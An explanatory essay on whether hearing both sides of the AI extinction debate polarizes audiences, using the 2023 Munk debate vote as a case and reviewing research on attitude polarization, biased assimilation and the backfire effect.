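# Does hearing both sides of the AI extinction argument polarize audiences?

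## What would it mean for an audience to polarize over AI extinction?

Some of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day cause human extinction. Others of equal standing think the danger is imaginary, or that engineers will deal with it as they go. When members of the public hear both cases side by side, their opinions might move closer together, all shift in the same direction, or stay the same. They might also move further apart, with believers and sceptics each seizing on the arguments that suit them. Psychologists have taken this last possibility seriously since a 1979 experiment on the death penalty.

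A debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 offers a rough test. The Munk Debates, which polls its audience before and after each event, debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The hall was sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the same line of research.

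All four made their cases beforehand in interviews with the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, and The Hub, a Canadian outlet, published the transcripts. Tegmark described three routes to disaster. A very capable system might pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals and wipe people out as a side effect, much as humans have wiped out other species by clearing rainforest. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might get hold of such a system. Or companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until humans are neither in control nor needed. Bengio also stressed misuse. On control, he argued that staying in operation helps a machine achieve almost any goal, and that engineers find it very hard to make a machine do exactly what they intend. He did not claim to know when machines would surpass people, but he thought work should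 start now even if that was twenty years away.

LeCun called AI safety an engineering problem, and compared the worry to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He argued that people will have to build superhuman AI step by step, so it will not appear overnight, that they can build it without any drive to dominate, and that they will stop if they can't make it safe. He expected the "good people", who are far more numerous and better funded, to have stronger AI than malicious users. Mitchell was more doubtful that superhuman AI is coming at all, and said that present systems have no desires or agency of their own. She granted that AI can magnify disinformation and bias, but thought that society has enough layers of resilience to keep such harms well short of ending humanity. She also thought that talk of extinction could do damage by distorting how people think about AI. Both speakers offered rebuttals,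 meaning arguments that AI extinction risk is absent, negligible or overstated, but a listener could easily accept one speaker's case and reject the other's.

### The vote

The fullest account of the vote is Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Von Wendt describes himself as heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. It is not known how many people replied. The first reported result was 61 to 39. A comment under von Wendt's post quotes a later official tally of 64 to 36, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point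 swing and names LeCun and Mitchell the winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, reports that they gained four points. Rounding could explain the difference between three points and four.

A three-point change is weak evidence for any conclusion when the second vote counted only people who answered an email. If nobody had changed their mind, but half of the motion's supporters and 57 percent of its opponents had replied, the second tally would still have been 64 to 36. Even if the replies were a random sample of the audience, 500 of them would have a margin of error of about four points either way.

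Even a flawless count would have shown only the net change in opinion, which is the number of people who left one side minus the number who joined it. If the same 100 people had voted twice, a move from 67 to 64 could mean that 3 of them switched, or that 36 supporters became opponents while all 33 opponents became supporters, for a total of 69 switches. The three-point change therefore doesn't support the statement in a Munk Debates (2023) news item, posted six days after the event, that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. Nor does it support a commenter under von Wendt's post who similarly concluded that the 92 percent who had called themselves persuadable largely were not persuaded.

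At least one person moved against the general trend. Another commenter on the same post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but shifted toward Bengio, mostly because the commenter already knew and agreed with LeCun and Mitchell's points.

### One result, four different audiences

People can also become much more or less convinced without switching sides. These changes are easier to see with a risk estimate than with a yes-or-no vote. The estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control, often called p(doom).

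In a hypothetical audience of 100, each listener votes for the motion if their risk estimate is 10 percent or more. Before the debate, 64 listeners say 30 percent, 3 waverers say 11 percent, and 33 say 4 percent. The first 67 are believers and the other 33 are sceptics, and they keep those labels even if their estimates later change. Here are four possible outcomes.

- Convergence: the 64 come down to 20 percent, the waverers to 8, and the sceptics go up to 7.
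- A shared shift: everybody comes down by two points.
- Polarization: the 64 go up to 40 percent and the sceptics down to 1, while the waverers slip to 5.
- Random switching: 15 of the 64 now say 4 percent and 12 of the sceptics now say 30, for reasons that have nothing to do with the debate. Perhaps they had never thought about the subject and gave whatever answer came to mind.

| | Believers' average | Sceptics' average | Gap | Switched sides | Vote |
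|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 29% | 4% | 25 points | – | 67–33 |
| Convergence | 19% | 7% | 12 points | 3 | 64–36 |
| Shared shift | 27% | 2% | 25 points | 3 | 64–36 |
| Polarization | 38% | 1% | 37 points | 3 | 64–36 |
| Random switching | 23% | 13% | 10 points | 27 | 64–36 |

All four audiences produce the Munk result. To tell them apart, researchers have to record what each person believed beforehand (the prior position) and match it to the same person's answer afterwards. This can be done at a live event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard, and found that 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice.

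In the last row of the table, the audience's opinions didn't really change, yet the gap between believers and sceptics shrank by more than it did under true convergence. This can happen through regression to the mean. When answers contain some noise, a group selected for high first answers will tend to score lower the second time, and a group selected for low first answers will tend to score higher. This can make an audience appear to converge and can hide real polarization, so matched answers are necessary but not enough to show whether an audience polarized.

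Whether the gap widens can also depend on the scale, especially with probabilities this small. In the shared shift, every listener dropped two points, so the gap in points stayed the same. But a drop from 30 to 28 percent lowers the estimate only slightly, while a drop from 4 to 2 percent halves it. A researcher who worked in odds would conclude that the sceptics had moved much further than the believers and that the gap had widened. Both descriptions are correct, which is a good reason for researchers to commit to a scale before they see the data.

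### What counts as polarization

Attitude polarization here means that people who start on opposite sides each become more extreme after receiving the same information. If believers become surer and sceptics don't change their views, the gap widens, but this doesn't count as polarization because only one side has become more extreme. The shared shift was an example of parallel updating, in which people with different starting views move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same. In a debate, the "same information" is two-sided exposure, which means hearing arguments for a claim together with arguments against it.

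Attitude polarization is easily confused with three related ideas. The backfire effect occurs when a message against a person's view leaves them holding that view more strongly. An audience can polarize without it, since a believer might become more convinced by listening to Bengio and ignoring LeCun. Biased assimilation means rating evidence that fits one's existing view as stronger than equally good evidence against it. This need not change anyone's mind, and people's views can move away from the arguments they rate more highly. The commenter who preferred the sceptics' arguments still moved toward Bengio. Motivated reasoning means searching for or judging evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. It can cause biased assimilation, but a person can also discount an argument because it conflicts with many other things they have good grounds to believe.

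Attitude strength is how stable, certain and resistant to change an attitude is, as distinct from how extreme it is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 90 percent after watching a video may be back at 10 percent within days, while someone at 2 percent may have held that view for decades. A debate could therefore strengthen attitudes without changing any risk estimates, if people left more confident in the same numbers. Researchers would detect this only if they asked about confidence separately.

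In everyday political use, polarization can also mean partisan division, a gap in average opinion between supporters of different parties. This gap can grow without anyone hearing a debate, for instance when a party's leaders take a position and their voters follow. Repeated polls can reveal the gap but cannot establish that arguments caused it. An audience could also split sharply over AI extinction without partisan division, if each party's supporters were spread evenly across both camps.

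Dislike of the people on the other side, which political scientists call affective polarization, can change independently of both. Von Wendt is only one listener, but he finished the debate still convinced that LeCun was wrong and with a better opinion of him than before. Another listener might have agreed with Mitchell's arguments but resented her for calling her opponents' concerns ungrounded speculation.

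### Probability, worry and policy

A person's view on AI extinction includes at least their estimate of the risk, how worried they feel, and what they want governments or companies to do. These are related, but none of them determines the others. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent might be very worried, while someone who puts it at 50 percent might oppose a pause in AI development because they think less careful developers would carry on. Mitchell rejected the motion outright, yet in her interview with The Hub she welcomed government efforts to regulate AI.

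Finding that people converge on regulation does not show that they converge on the risk. People could also split over policy while their estimates of the probability of extinction barely change. It is safer to measure these views separately, as Kestin and Soares did when they asked about probability, confidence and whether the risk should be a global priority.

The wording of the question makes the votes harder to interpret. Griffiths used "existential" to cover both the end of human civilization and a setback from which it could never regain its previous course, which is considerably broader than extinction. The motion named no probability, so two people who both put the risk at 3 percent could have voted on opposite sides, one because 3 percent is small and the other because it is far too high for the end of civilization. Informed observers can also mistake what an estimate refers to. Von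 Wendt originally listed Bengio's probability of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent, then corrected it after a comment written in the first person as Bengio explained that the figure was for superhuman AI.

### The least a study would need

Four things seem to me to be the minimum for anyone who wants to show that two-sided exposure polarizes an audience.

To test whether hearing both sides polarizes an audience, a study needs to measure people's positions on AI extinction beforehand, randomly assign them to hear the arguments or join a control group, and ask both groups the same questions at the same times. It also needs to test whether the effect of the arguments depends on people's initial positions.

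A simple equation shows how these fit together. Let P be a person's prior risk estimate and Y the later one, and let T be 1 for people who heard both sides and 0 for the control group. Leaving out random error, the researcher fits

Y = a + bT + cP + dTP

to everybody's answers. The effect of hearing the debate on a person who started at P is then b + dP. If d is zero, everyone shifts by the same amount b, which is parallel updating. If d is negative, the debate brings believers and sceptics closer together than they would otherwise have been. If d is positive, it drives them apart.

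Attitude polarization requires b + dP to be negative among sceptics and positive among believers. A positive d is not enough, because if believers go up by ten points and sceptics by two, the gap grows but both groups have moved toward believing in the risk. If we leave out the three waverers and assume that a control group's estimates would not have changed, b is −5 and d is 0.5 in the invented polarized audience. The effect is then a fall of 3 points for those who began at 4 percent and a rise of 10 points for those who began at 30 percent, and it changes sign at a prior estimate of 10 percent.

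The control group corrects for regression to the mean. People who answer at random switch answers whether or not they have heard a debate, so their switching shows up in c, which is common to both groups, and leaves b and d at about zero. The comparison also removes the effect of any news that breaks between the two surveys. Random assignment matters because people who choose to attend a debate on extinction differ from those who stay at home. Kestin and Soares had neither a control group nor random assignment, and nor did the Munk Debates, which were running a public event.

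Even this design has limitations. Researchers can't assign prior positions at random, and people who start with high estimates may also be younger or better informed, so age or knowledge may explain why believers and sceptics respond differently. Listeners may also give the answer they think the organisers want. Finally, the test needs a large sample. With equal numbers of believers and sceptics, the difference between the two groups' average responses has twice the standard error of the overall average response, so measuring it equally precisely takes about four times as many people. A small study can therefore easily find that a debate moved its audience on average but provide almost no evidence about whether it polarized them.

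## Where does the idea that hearing both sides hardens opinion come from?

Psychologists suspected that balanced arguments might divide people long before anyone tested the idea on the death penalty. Barber (2012), in *Attitudinal Responses to Mixed Evidence*, traces the suspicion to Robert Thouless, who studied religious belief in the 1930s. Thouless found that when people met influences both for and against a belief, most came to accept or reject it with more conviction rather than settle in the middle. He called this the principle of certainty. In 1945 L. L. Thurstone compared attitudes at different stages of political campaigns and found that they had clustered into two camps by the end. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because undecided voters have to choose a candidate before election day, and their choices alone would empty the middle of the scale.

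Another experiment led more directly to the famous one. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then told them at random that they had done well or badly. Soon afterwards the experimenters admitted that the scores were fake. People told they had done well still rated themselves above average, and those told they had done badly still rated themselves below average. If people can keep a belief after its only evidence has been discredited, they should easily keep one when they meet the ambiguous evidence of everyday life.

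Ross and Lepper then joined Charles Lord to study a political dispute. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), they predicted that opposing camps who saw the same mixed evidence would end up further apart, and reported that this happened. Claims that hearing both sides hardens opinion usually trace back to this experiment. Neither it nor its follow-up studies were about AI, so any lesson for arguments about extinction is an inference from other issues.

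### Forty-eight students and two invented studies

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment and describe the original procedure in detail in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. The experimenters first asked 151 Stanford undergraduates in class whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then invited back 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents whose three answers were consistent. The other two thirds of the class, including anyone who was undecided, took no further part.

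Each student read about two fictitious studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, while the other followed murder rates over time. In Guess and Coppock's updated version of the neighbouring-states study, the imaginary researchers examined ten pairs of states, and in eight pairs the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate. Critics complained that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. The researchers replied that they had tried new pairs and found the same pattern in seven out of ten. Readers could find reasons in this material to dismiss the study or to believe it.

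Lord and colleagues varied which conclusion and which method came first. Some students read that the comparison of neighbouring states supported deterrence, and others read that it counted against it. So if supporters of the death penalty preferred the study that agreed with them, they couldn't all have been responding to a better method.

The students first read a card that gave only one study's result, then rated how much their attitude to the death penalty and their belief in deterrence had changed, on scales from −8 to 8. Next they read a card that described the study's method and criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining their ratings, and again rated how much their attitude and belief had changed. They then repeated the sequence with the other study.

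As predicted, each side rated the study that supported its view more highly, a pattern called biased assimilation. For quality, supporters gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.5 and the anti-deterrence study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Opponents thus rated even the study that agreed with them slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern.

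The students' reports of how their views on the death penalty had changed are more surprising. Positive numbers in the table mean a group reported moving toward supporting it.

| What the students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-deterrence study, result only | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Anti-deterrence study, result only | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Pro-deterrence study, with details and criticism | +0.8 | −0.9 |
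| Anti-deterrence study, with details and criticism | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both studies in full, combined | +1.5 | −1.7 |

When the students had seen only a study's result, both camps reported moving in the direction it supported. Supporters of the death penalty became slightly less favourable after reading that it doesn't deter murder, and opponents became slightly less opposed after reading that it does. Each camp moved further when the result supported its own view. After the students had read the details and the criticisms, the supposed findings made little difference to how their views changed. Supporters reported becoming more favourable after either study, by almost the same amount, and opponents reported becoming less favourable after either one.

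Beliefs about deterrence followed the same pattern, with final changes of +1.4 for supporters and −1.8 for opponents. Taken at face value, this is attitude polarization. The response to the unwelcome study alone would also count as a backfire effect.

### How a hostile study could strengthen a belief

Lord and colleagues' explanation was that people accept agreeable evidence at face value and look for flaws in the rest. There is good evidence for the second half. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer scrutinising arguments that conflicted with their prior beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. This bias would also explain why the 1979 students drew apart most clearly after they had seen the criticisms, which gave each side a reason to reject the study it disliked.

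But fault-finding alone can't explain why opinions harden. A death penalty supporter who dismisses an opposing study as worthless should end up where she began. To become *more* supportive, she has to treat the study's weakness as evidence for her own side. Barber includes this among the processes that Lord and colleagues had in mind, along with selective memory for the strengths of supporting evidence and the weaknesses of opposing evidence. A believer in AI extinction risk would be doing the same thing if he found a hole in a rebuttal and thought, "If that's the best the sceptics can do, the danger must be real." In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) later tried to reduce the bias by getting people to imagine that they might be wrong.

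People who hear both sides can sometimes polarize just by discounting the argument they dislike, even if they don't treat it as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a believer puts the risk of AI extinction at 30 percent and a sceptic puts it at 10 percent. Each gives full weight to the argument they like and half weight to the other. If each argument would move an unbiased listener by 4 points, the believer goes up by 4 and down by 2, ending at 32 percent. The sceptic goes up by 2 and down by 4, ending at 8 percent. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 24.

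In a less even debate, the case for extinction risk might be worth only 2 points to an unbiased listener and the rebuttal 6. The believer then goes up by 2 and down by 3, ending at 29 percent, while the sceptic goes up by 1 and down by 6, ending at 5 percent. The listeners are just as biased as before and the gap between them has grown, but there is no attitude polarization because both have moved toward the sceptical side. With this amount of discounting, the pair polarizes only when the stronger argument is less than twice as strong as the weaker one.

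Real people also seem to respond to the quality of arguments while favouring their own side. In the experiments behind *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, participants rated arguments on two controversial social issues and, as usual, gave higher ratings to those that supported their own views. But their attitudes changed in line with a combination of the arguments' objective strength and the bias in their ratings. The bias was greater among people who were more emotionally involved in the issue, but not among those who knew more about it or were more politically sophisticated. Guess and Coppock point out that a person can call a study poor and still move some way toward its conclusion.

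### Reported change and measured change

The Stanford students were asked how much their attitudes had changed, rather than having their attitudes compared before and after. That question is surprisingly difficult to answer, because a student has to recall her earlier attitude, compare it with her present one and put a number on the difference. If she has just written an essay on what is wrong with the other side's study, she may feel that she has become more in favour of the death penalty when her attitude is the same. She might also use a scale that runs from "against" to "in favour" to mark which side she is on, rather than how much she has changed.

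People misremember their earlier attitudes, but not always in the same direction. In two experiments published as *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion* (2016), groups of four to six like-minded people discussed political topics and became more extreme. Afterwards they remembered their earlier attitudes as more extreme than they had been, so they underestimated how far they had moved. If the same thing happened after a two-sided debate, asking people how much they had changed would underestimate any polarization.

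In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) compared how much people said their views had changed with how much their answers changed. According to Barber, participants rated their view of the death penalty or affirmative action from −50 to +50, read arguments from both sides, rated how much they thought they had changed, and then answered the original question again. Miller and colleagues counted anyone beyond 35 in either direction as extreme and the rest as moderate, which let them check whether polarization depended on how strongly people felt at the start.

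On the death penalty, people again reported that their views had polarized, generally more so if they started out extreme, but comparing their answers before and after showed no polarization. On affirmative action, people rated the essays in a strongly biased way but didn't even report polarizing, which makes it a very clear case of biased assimilation without attitude polarization.

Miller and colleagues also tested whether the reported changes affected how forcefully people argued for their views in essays. People who said they had become more extreme did not write especially strong essays, but those who said they had become less extreme wrote relatively weak ones. These reports therefore carry some information, but they are a poor substitute for asking the same question twice.

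Comparing answers before and after has its own weaknesses. Someone who starts at +50 on a scale that stops at +50 can't give a more extreme answer, even if a debate strengthens his view. Regression to the mean also makes polarization harder to detect. Both problems would have been serious for the 48 Stanford students, whom the experimenters chose for their strong views. They are less serious for Miller and colleagues' moderates, who had plenty of room to become more extreme. The missing polarization therefore counts against the 1979 interpretation but doesn't refute it.

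Guess and Coppock think both ways of measuring change miss a more basic problem. In 2014, they gave the 1979 materials, with updated details, to 118 people online, of whom 50 supported the death penalty and 68 opposed it. The changes these people reported closely matched those in the original study. After reading both studies in full, supporters reported moving 2.6 points toward the death penalty and opponents reported moving 3.1 points away from it. But when Guess and Coppock compared the same people's answers before and after, they found no attitude polarization. They add that no earlier replication with before-and-after measurement had found it either.

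Guess and Coppock's main objection is that the original experiment had no control group. Every student read one study on each side, so nobody knows what they would have reported after reading two studies on the same side, or none. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned other participants to different mixtures of evidence, and both supporters and opponents moved toward the evidence they received. Their replication of the 1979 finding succeeded, so it wasn't a fluke, as results from small psychology experiments often are. People do report that mixed evidence has made their views more extreme, but it was a mistake to treat those reports as proof that it had.

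### Taking a position for the first time

Lord and colleagues studied people who already had firm views. A general audience also includes people with no view, and when they form moderate opinions, the audience can appear to have polarized. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated two kinds of change that researchers had grouped together. Kuhn and Lao regard a move from a moderate position to a more extreme one as genuine polarization, and suggest calling a move from neutral to a moderate opinion "articulating a position".

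People who form their first opinion at an AI debate are not showing attitude polarization, because they didn't start on a side. If two people arrive without an opinion, one may leave thinking that extinction is a moderately serious risk and the other that the worry is a bit silly. They now disagree where they didn't before, and a chart of the whole audience would show fewer people in the middle, much as there were after Thurstone's campaigns.

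Kuhn and Lao concluded that genuine polarization after mixed evidence occurs, but infrequently. This is compatible with the before-and-after replications, which found no polarization, because a few people can become more extreme even when the opposing camps, on average, do not. Some of those people might have become more extreme without hearing any arguments. Barber's own four studies suggest that starting with an extreme view doesn't determine whether someone polarizes. Participants read statements for and against abortion rights, gun control, tax increases or environmental preservation. The extremity of their initial attitudes predicted how they changed in every study, but the pattern differed from study to study.

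Kuhn and Lao also offered evidence that thinking about the issue, rather than the new evidence, changes people's attitudes in these experiments. Abraham Tesser and Claudia Cowan had found something similar in 1975 on a non-political subject. They showed people short lists of adjectives describing imaginary individuals and asked how likeable each individual was. Half the participants then thought about the individual for ninety seconds, while the other half worked on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Those who had thought about the individual gave more extreme ratings afterwards, and the effect was larger when they had fewer adjectives to go on. Tesser and Cowan proposed that people left to think come up with more reasons for the opinion they already have.

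This makes it harder to choose a control group. If researchers compare people who watch a debate about AI extinction with people who do nothing, any difference could come from the arguments or from half an hour of thinking about extinction. A better comparison would add a group who think or write about the question without hearing either case. If that group polarized just as much, there would be no reason to attribute the polarization to the arguments.

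### Viewers of a presidential debate

Reading summaries of criminology research is very different from watching two people argue on a stage. The early study closest to a live debate is a 2002 experiment by Geoffrey Munro and colleagues on how viewers judged the 1996 US presidential debate between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Viewers tended to find the arguments of the candidate they already favoured more convincing, so biased assimilation also occurred with a real debate, not only when people read fictitious research in a laboratory. Viewers of the first debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney in 2012 similarly thought that their own candidate had made the stronger arguments and won.

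Presidential debates are an unusually favourable setting for biased assimilation because most viewers identify with a party, have known both candidates for months, and want one of them to win. Few people in the Toronto audience can have had comparable loyalties to Yoshua Bengio or Yann LeCun. It is reasonable to expect some biased assimilation at a debate about AI extinction, though probably less than at a debate between Clinton and Dole. This is a guess based on American politics.

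## How often do opposing arguments harden opinion when the effect is tested again?

By the mid-1990s, researchers who compared people's answers before and after they read mixed evidence had repeatedly failed to find attitude polarization. Taber and Lodge suggested two reasons in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). Psychologists had used dry arguments that gave readers little reason to argue against them. They had also measured attitudes with a single question, and people with firm views already answered near the end of the scale, leaving little room for their answers to become more extreme.

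Taber and Lodge took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real campaigning groups, including the National Rifle Association, and measured students' attitudes on each issue with six questions. They ran two nearly identical studies with 262 students in total at Stony Brook University in New York. On one issue, each student chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, knowing which group each came from but not what it said. On the other, each student read and rated four arguments for and four against. Taber and Lodge asked the students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

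Only the rating task required students to read both sides. When students could choose what to read, the most politically knowledgeable third took 70 to 75 percent of their arguments from groups they agreed with. In the rating task, most students rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, spent longer on the opposing ones, and mostly criticized those when writing down their thoughts. Students with weak feelings or little political knowledge showed much less of this bias, and sometimes none.

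To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge put each attitude on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and fitted a line that predicts students' later positions from their earlier ones. A slope of 1 means that the distance between people stayed the same, and a slope above 1 means that they drew apart. For the most knowledgeable students, after they had rated both sides' arguments on affirmative action, the line was

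later position = −0.148 + 1.268 × earlier position.

A supporter who began at 0.8 would end at about 0.87, and an opponent who began at 0.3 would end at about 0.23. Both would become more extreme, which is attitude polarization in the full sense. On gun control the slope was 1.15, which passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. Students with the strongest feelings had slopes of 1.30 and 1.21 on the two issues, while those with the weakest feelings had slopes close to 1.

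This is much better evidence than the 1979 experiment because Taber and Lodge asked the same questions twice, and random noise in the first answers would tend to pull the slope below 1. But each of these subgroups had only about 40 students. The studies also had no control group, so thinking about the issue might have produced some of the change by itself.

### The correction that backfired

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, tested how people respond when a news story contradicts a politician. In autumn 2005, they gave 130 undergraduates a mock Associated Press article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. One version also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. The students then said how much they agreed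 that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

Among the 33 conservatives, 32 percent of those who read the uncorrected article agreed, compared with 64 percent of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, 22 percent agreed without the correction and 13 percent agreed with it. The conservatives' reaction made the backfire effect famous. If about half of the conservatives read each version, five people answering differently would account for the gap between them.

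Nyhan and Reifler tested corrections again in spring 2006, with 197 students and several topics. Another correction backfired. Among 60 conservatives, 36 percent of those who did not read the correction agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 67 percent of those who did. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research had no clear effect on liberals, the group most inclined to believe the claim, though it worked on everyone else. A correction of a claim about Afghanistan from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* had no notable effect. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording, conservatives who read the correction were more likely than other conservatives to accept that Iraq had not had the weapons.

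Backfire appeared in two of five experiments, but not in a close repeat of the best-known one. Nyhan and Reifler offered several possible reasons for the reversal. Republican politicians had stopped using weapons of mass destruction to justify the war, conservatives may have cared less about Iraq by then, and the new question left less room for argument. All are plausible, but nobody predicted the reversal.

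They thought the backfires happened because people who argue hard enough against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with. Taber and Lodge thought something similar was happening to their students. This explanation implies that hardening depends on effort, since a reader who dismisses a correction without arguing against it comes up with no new reasons.

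### Fifty-two corrections

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same effect on a far larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarized subjects on which backfire should be most likely. None of the corrections backfired, and people generally moved toward the facts even when the facts were unfavorable to their side.

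A difference in materials does not easily explain the result. In the journal version of *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter kept Nyhan and Reifler's statistical model and their measures of agreement and ideology, and reused the article about Bush and Iraq. They added claims from both parties, such as Donald Trump's that the true unemployment rate was above 30 percent. Readers could easily accept some of the corrections without rejecting the original claim. For example, Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, had said that Barack Obama stood for an unlimited right to abortion, and the "correction" was that the number of abortions had fallen during Obama's first term.

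But the politics had changed by the 2010s, and conservatives may have cared much less about Iraq's weapons than they did in 2005. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) calls the new numbers convincing but adds that they do not rule out backfire for other attitudes or in other countries. Wood and Porter did not claim that people had become impartial, and they said in a 2016 interview with the journalism site Poynter that people were especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side.

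Corrections may fail to backfire because most people avoid the mental effort of arguing with them. Flynn and Li, in their summary of *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, interpret the findings as support for this idea. Taber and Lodge's students had less chance to avoid that effort because they had to sit in a laboratory and rate every argument. People who buy tickets to a debate on AI extinction are probably more like those students than like people taking an online survey, so Wood and Porter's results do not settle how a debate audience would react.

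These experiments also tested beliefs about facts, such as the unemployment rate, which a reader can look up. Listeners who hear a rebuttal of AI extinction risk have to judge an uncertain future, so experiments on attitudes are a closer comparison.

### Moving in parallel

Guess and Coppock repeated the death penalty experiment as one of three large survey experiments, with the other two on gun control and the minimum wage, and found no attitude polarization on any of the three issues. Velez and Liu (2024) point out in *Confronting Core Issues* that the gun control experiment ran only days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. If heated public feeling were enough to make people polarize, that experiment should have shown it.

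Coppock later argued in a book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), that people normally update in parallel, meaning that a message moves supporters and opponents of its conclusion in the same direction and by about the same amount. To test this, a researcher estimates the message's effect separately among people who already leaned toward its conclusion and people who leaned against it. If opponents simply ignored the message, its effect on them would be close to zero.

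Velez and Liu report that Coppock found, across a wide range of survey experiments, that people moved toward the evidence by about the same amount wherever they had started. He left out cues about which political group favoured which side, which are a large part of real politics. But Velez and Liu also report that in Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), telling people that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with a message did not substantially weaken the message's effect.

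Most of Coppock's experiments tested how people respond to a message rather than to an exchange between two speakers. If each side of a debate moves everyone in the same direction and by the same amount, and the effects add up, then everyone moves by the difference between the two. An argument that raises every listener's risk estimate by four points, followed by a rebuttal that lowers it by four, would leave the whole audience where it began. With a weaker rebuttal, believers and sceptics would both become more worried. Coppock's experiments cannot show whether arguments about AI extinction add up this way.

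Nyhan has largely accepted the newer evidence. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls backfire "extremely rare in practice" and says that journalists and researchers read far too much into his paper with Reifler. ABC News, for example, had reported that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter to test a correction of a Trump claim about crime, and found that it made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both presidential candidates.

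### Insults and core beliefs

People who still expected hardening could reasonably point out that Taber and Lodge's theory applies above all to people with strong feelings, and that a given participant may not care about an issue the researcher took from the news. Someone might be indifferent to gun control but passionate about care for military veterans.

Velez and Liu got around this by asking each participant to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, then turned the answer into a statement that the person could agree or disagree with, and wrote arguments about it. Participants named 66 topics. In the second experiment, 76 percent said they had held their view for more than four years.

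The researchers ran five experiments, three in late 2022 and two in October 2023. The table shows how each treatment changed people's attitudes to their chosen issue, relative to a comparison group. Negative numbers mean their positions softened.

| Experiment | What people read | Comparison group read | Extremity | Certainty or willingness to defend the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,782 people) | Two short arguments on each side, or four against | Four supporting arguments | No clear change | −0.88 on a 0–100 scale in one of four comparisons, otherwise no clear change |
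| 2 (1,137 people) | The same | The same | No clear change | −0.05 to −0.18 on a 1–9 scale |
| 3 (2,000 recruited) | A civil paragraph against | An unrelated text | −0.51 on a 1–7 scale | −0.01 on a 1–9 scale |
| 4 (2,017 recruited) | A hostile paragraph against | An unrelated text | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| 5 (1,922 people) | A civil paragraph against | An unrelated text | +0.09, not significant | −0.22 |
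| 5 (same experiment) | A hostile paragraph against | An unrelated text | +0.20 | −0.02, not significant |

The extremity column shows how strongly people agreed with their own position in the first three experiments, and how willing they were to bear costs for it in the last two. Velez and Liu call the first measure attitude strength, although it is closer to extremity than to stability or certainty. The final column shows certainty in the first three experiments, and willingness to defend the position in settings such as a public interview or a campus speech in the last two.

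The first two experiments are the closest to a debate, because some participants read both sides. To encourage polarization, Velez and Liu told half the participants not to worry about whether the arguments were accurate and to consider what the statements meant to them in light of their existing beliefs. They also had everyone write down their thoughts, which made it hard to avoid arguing back. In the first experiment, 9 percent of the comments on supporting arguments were dismissive, compared with 25 percent of the comments on opposing ones. In the second, people rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and this bias was larger for the issue they cared about than for one they cared little about. These are the conditions that should produce polarization under Taber and Lodge's theory, yet people who read both sides became no more extreme, and where their certainty changed at all,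 it fell.

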